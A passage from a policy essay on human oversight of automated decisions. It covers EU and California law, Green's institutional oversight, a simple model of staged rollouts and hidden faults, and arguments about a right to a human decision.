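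The word "solely" leaves a loophole, which the EU's Court of Justice partly closed in December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no effective protection, because SCHUFA could say it had only calculated a probability and the bank could not explain the score.

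The judgment treats a system according to its real influence, much as the EDPS wants organisations to do with quasi-automation. However, a court still has to determine how heavily a lender relied on a score. A high rate of agreement between the lender's decisions and the scores would not settle this, just as it does not for the Durham police.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording, partly to make clear that a company can use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package of GDPR amendments on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations will begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its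 own position. The old wording therefore still applies. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since relaxed it through a 2025 Act, which lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards such as human review on request.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than Article 22 by specifying what human oversight should achieve. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk. Providers must also enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" of automation bias.

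Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names and, as far as they know, the first named in any EU law. They found no reason for the choice in the drafting history. Singling out this bias could mean that legislators were more willing to tolerate human error than to let machines take over decisions, but the final text does not say so.

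Their main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of the two that matter. Automation bias depends partly on a system's design, which the provider controls, and partly on workload, training and accountability, which depend on the organisation that uses the system. The provider of the benefits agency's software could put a warning about automation bias on the login screen while the agency gives each caseworker two minutes per file. The agency must choose overseers with the necessary competence, but only the provider has to make them aware of the bias.

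A provider may therefore treat Article 14 as a duty to display a notice. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts should interpret it as requiring measures that reduce automation bias. But it would be hard to prove that a provider had failed, since one wrong decision does not establish bias and often nobody knows what the right decision was. They also warn that a provider could protect itself by encouraging users to doubt everything, which would shift the consequences of wrongful overrides to the agency and its claimants. They make two suggestions, either of which would improve on a notice. The technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on how people use AI, and both the provider and the agency should be accountable.

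Article 14 has had little chance to work. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU adopted changes to the Act on 29 June, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 National Law Review article, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the later one for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

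California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers a narrower set of decisions and takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* describes its two main rules. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use it if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the data about the employee that the system used.

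The law's weakness is that it lets a reviewer corroborate a system's output with the same data the system used. Suppose a warehouse dismisses a woman because its system recorded eight absences, but the door reader had failed to register her badge on those days. A reviewer who asked her supervisor would learn that she had been at work, but one who relied on the badge records would wrongly confirm all eight absences. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation" whenever a system's output assisted such a decision. That would have been a much better safeguard, though it would also have cost more.

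The law does not define "primarily relies", but it eases the employee's burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. This sensibly addresses the problem the SCHUFA judgment leaves, because the employer has the records. The penalty is only $500 per violation, although public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) notes that a union contract can waive the new rules if it meets certain conditions.

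Newsom vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, calling it overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The federal government has challenged a state AI law in court, but no federal measure had overridden any such law by early November 2026, according to Dickinson Wright's *The Boss Is Watching. Now The Law Is Watching The Boss* (2026).

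### Green's alternative

Green would make the organisation prove its case before it uses a system. In the first stage of his institutional oversight, an agency writes a public report to justify the algorithm. It has to check first whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning a use so unjust that greater accuracy could not excuse it. He puts police facial recognition in this category. For other uses, the answer depends on how much the decision requires discretion and how far rigorous, open testing shows the algorithm to be reliable:

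| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or nearly so | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

The top left cell shows that Green is less opposed to automation than his criticism of human oversight might suggest. In the benefits agency, a program could add up a claimant's payslips without supervision, while a caseworker would decide whether her circumstances amounted to hardship.

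If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must test how well they do so. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the staff who will use the system, then monitoring once it is in use. None of the policies he studied required such a test in advance.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body has to approve the report. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. Another is the way US federal agencies publish proposed regulations and respond to comments. Either would force an agency's leaders to defend the system under their own names, making it harder to blame a clerk later.

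But the agency would still write the report. The Cabinet proposal for Robodebt did not mention income averaging, and a public report by the same officials might have left it out too. Green's process therefore needs someone outside the agency who can inspect the system and its data directly.

### A small chance of a large failure

Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers make 500 mistakes a year in 10,000 claims. A new system would normally make only 250, but there is a probability *q* that it has a hidden fault, in which case it will wrong 5,000 people. The expected number of errors is:

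250(1 − *q*) + 5,000*q* = 250 + 4,750*q*

This exceeds 500 once *q* passes 250/4,750, or about 5.3 percent. A system that halves errors in a normal year can therefore make more errors on average than the caseworkers if it has more than about a one-in-19 chance of a serious fault. Testing it only in normal conditions would not reveal this.

The agency could instead start with a random 1,000 claims and leave the other 9,000 to caseworkers. The system could then wrong at most 1,000 people, or about 500 if the fault affects half of all claims. This cap alone does not change the 5.3 percent threshold, because it reduces the benefit of a good system and the harm from a faulty one in the same proportion. Its main value is that the agency can find out whether the system is faulty before using it on every claim.

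The next table adds up the errors over two years. It assumes that the agency discovers any fault by the end of the first year and then goes back to using caseworkers.

| | Errors if there is no fault | Errors if there is a fault | Average if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the caseworkers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Automate every claim at once | 500 | 5,500 | 1,000 |
| Automate 1,000 claims, then all if sound | 725 | 1,450 | about 800 |

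The staged release has the fewest expected errors if *q* is between about 5 and 38 percent. The agency should automate at once if *q* is below that range, because the delay would cause more errors than it prevents. It should keep its caseworkers if *q* is above that range.

In practice nobody will know *q*, and estimates can vary widely. NASA's estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle, for example, differed by a factor of 1,000. A staged release makes such disagreements less important. Suppose the supplier puts the chance of a fault at 1 percent and the caseworkers put it at 10 percent. Compared with automating at once, starting small will result in about 180 more errors on average if the supplier is right, and about 200 fewer if the caseworkers are right.

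The expected number of errors also understates the harm from a large failure, because organisations can correct only so many errors at a time. If the agency can reopen 50 cases a month, it will need more than eight years to reopen 5,000.

A small first stage can still miss a fault. If a fault affects one claim in 1,000, there is about a 37 percent chance that it will not appear in the first 1,000 claims. A fault that rare would wrong only about ten people a year at this agency, but hundreds of other agencies might use the same software. A first stage run in June will also miss a fault that appears only in January, when seasonal workers apply. A major update can introduce a new fault, so the agency should release that in stages too.

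### Matching the limit to the failure

Different failures call for different limits, and a staged release deals with only one of them.

| Failure | Limit |
|---|---|
| The new process makes more mistakes than the old one | Proof before use |
| A hidden fault affects thousands of people before anyone notices | Staged release |
| Reviewers confirm whatever the system recommends | Appeal to someone independent |
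| The same person gets the same wrong answer everywhere | Varied systems |
| Wrong decisions look normal, or the system predicts the wrong thing | Outcome audits |
| Nobody can undo the harm | Prohibition |

Proving that a system works before using it need not take long. To detect a fall in the error rate from 5 to 2.5 percent by the usual statistical standards, the benefits agency would need about 900 claims decided the old way and 900 decided with the new system. Specialists would have to investigate all of them to establish the correct decisions. That is a lot of work for one office, but 1,800 claims is a small number compared with the 10,000 the system will decide each year. If caseworkers will be reviewing the system's output, the test has to include them.

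The independence of an appeal depends on the evidence as well as the reviewer. Under a 2024 legal settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial-recognition match, or put him in a photo line-up unless other evidence links him to the crime. The line-up rule matters because the software looks for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness may pick out the same wrong man. The line-up would then seem to confirm the match without being independent of it. An appeals officer at the benefits agency should likewise ask the employer about a claimant's pay instead of rereading the figure the system used.

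Appeals cannot be the main safeguard, because people have to start them. As Green points out, many people don't know they can ask for a review or lack the means to, and the harm may be done before they get an answer. If the agency wrongly refuses 400 people, 10 percent of them appeal and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, it will correct 32 of its mistakes. Appeals are much more valuable if the agency keeps paying claimants while they appeal and uses each successful appeal to look for similar cases, which did not happen under Robodebt.

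Varied systems are useful mainly where people can apply elsewhere, as they can for a loan. Variety is worth less if it means using bad models or if the models make the same mistakes. Regulators could watch for applicants whom every lender rejects. A benefits agency has no competitors, so variety is probably most useful at the appeal, where a different method can check the original decision.

In an outcome audit, an auditor looks for errors that nobody reports. She could investigate 300 random refusals from the 2,000 that the agency makes in a year. If she finds no wrongful refusals, she can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, or fewer than 20 people a year. (When a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.) But she has to choose the cases herself and get the records directly, since officials deceived the Ombudsman who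 examined Robodebt. She also has to check that the system predicts the right thing, since the one in the American health program did not.

Prohibition is the hardest of these limits to justify by fallibility. A wrongful deportation or a death is irreversible whether a person or a program made the decision, and asylum judges disagree so much that many of their refusals must be wrong. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to use whichever method makes fewer mistakes. The case for prohibition is stronger if nobody can measure the outcome either, as is often true of asylum. The agency then cannot prove that a program decides better, and neither a small initial rollout nor an audit would reveal the worst errors. A single system could repeat a fatal mistake for years, whereas after one judge's mistake a different judge may decide the next case correctly.

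An organisation may need to prohibit automation for only one of the possible outcomes. Canada's immigration department uses software to approve the eligibility of some routine visitor-visa applicants, but leaves refusals to officers. The benefits agency could do the same by letting its system grant claims but not refuse them. Applicants with simple cases would get their money sooner, and staff would have more time for the difficult ones. The system would still grant some claims wrongly, and staff might be biased against any claim it did not approve.

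Green justifies his red lines differently. He would prohibit police facial recognition because he thinks it is unjust even when it works. He may be right, but this view needs a separate argument about surveillance and rights, because human fallibility doesn't support it.

### Objections to the limits

Supporters of automation often complain that critics compare algorithms with perfection. Coglianese and Lai are right that the proper comparison is with the people who make the decisions now. The calculations above make that comparison, but they leave out the hidden faults that human organisations also have. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a mistaken memo from head office will lead the caseworkers to wrong 2,000 people instead of 500. Their expected errors then rise from 500 to 575, and the system is better on average as long as *q* stays below 6.8 percent.

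This is a strong objection to Green, who would keep human decision-making by default until an agency has proved its case. If the existing process is very bad, waiting for proof will harm people too. A fair rule would require less evidence where the current error rate is high and mistakes are easy to reverse, and more where a failure would be large or permanent. It would still require some evidence, because an agency cannot know that a system is better than its staff until it has measured both.

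Rule-makers are fallible too. The EU chose the word "solely", and a court later had to deal with one of the loopholes this created. California's legislators replaced an independent investigation with a check that may use the same faulty data. An EU-wide rule can also produce the kind of shared error that critics fear from algorithms, because any mistake in the rule applies in every member state at once.

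Rule-makers can also misjudge a system, so the best limits are those that still work when they do. For example, capping the first release at 1,000 claims can prevent the worst outcome even if the regulator is wrong about almost everything, whereas requiring a particular kind of explanation works only if the regulator is right about how people respond to explanations. Legislators could also test their rules in one region or give them an expiry date, though this would be inconvenient for companies that want the same rules everywhere. A limit that is too strict may last a long time because nobody sees the mistakes that a better system would have prevented.

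Mullainathan argues that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. This is a more serious challenge, because it would make automation a remedy for hidden error. In an earlier study he helped run, researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 invented CVs. Applicants with white-sounding names received about 50 percent more replies than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. This was strong evidence of discrimination, but the study could not show what any particular manager was thinking or how to change that thinking.

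Researchers can test an algorithm much more directly than they can test a person's judgment, but only if they have access to it. Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had calculated his scores, and outsiders cannot rerun a program that its owner keeps secret. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Mullainathan and three co-authors argued that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, but only if the law requires organisations to keep the necessary records and let others examine them. Mullainathan's argument therefore counts against a general ban but supports audits and record-keeping as conditions of use.

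Other critics of automation would object to this focus on error because they believe a person deserves a human decision about something as important as her liberty, even if a machine would be more accurate. Green cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising, and the view that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context.

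The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubted that there should be a general right of this kind. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considered four possible grounds for it:

- People might decide more accurately.
- The person affected might have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons.
- Machine decisions might not be reasoned or individual enough for a government to rely on.
- Automated decisions might harm society more widely.

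He concluded that none of them justifies a general right and instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Calibration here means that predictions match what happens, so that of every 100 defendants with a predicted 20 percent risk of missing court, about 20 miss it.

Huq's doubts are persuasive for many routine decisions. A human official may also ignore what a claimant tells her, or give a reason that has little to do with why she refused the claim. Criminal sentencing is a harder case for Huq, because it involves condemning the offender as well as predicting what he will do, and many people would deny that a computer can condemn anyone. If they are right, better calibration will not answer their objection. But their case for human judges then rests on what punishment is, and would be just as strong if judges never made mistakes.

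Dignity also does not justify the kind of human involvement that most laws require. A claimant may care less about who made the first decision than about getting an explanation and a chance to correct the record. She would get both at a hearing with an official who has time to listen and the power to change the result, but neither from a caseworker who spends two minutes on her file before confirming the refusal, even though a human has formally made the decision.
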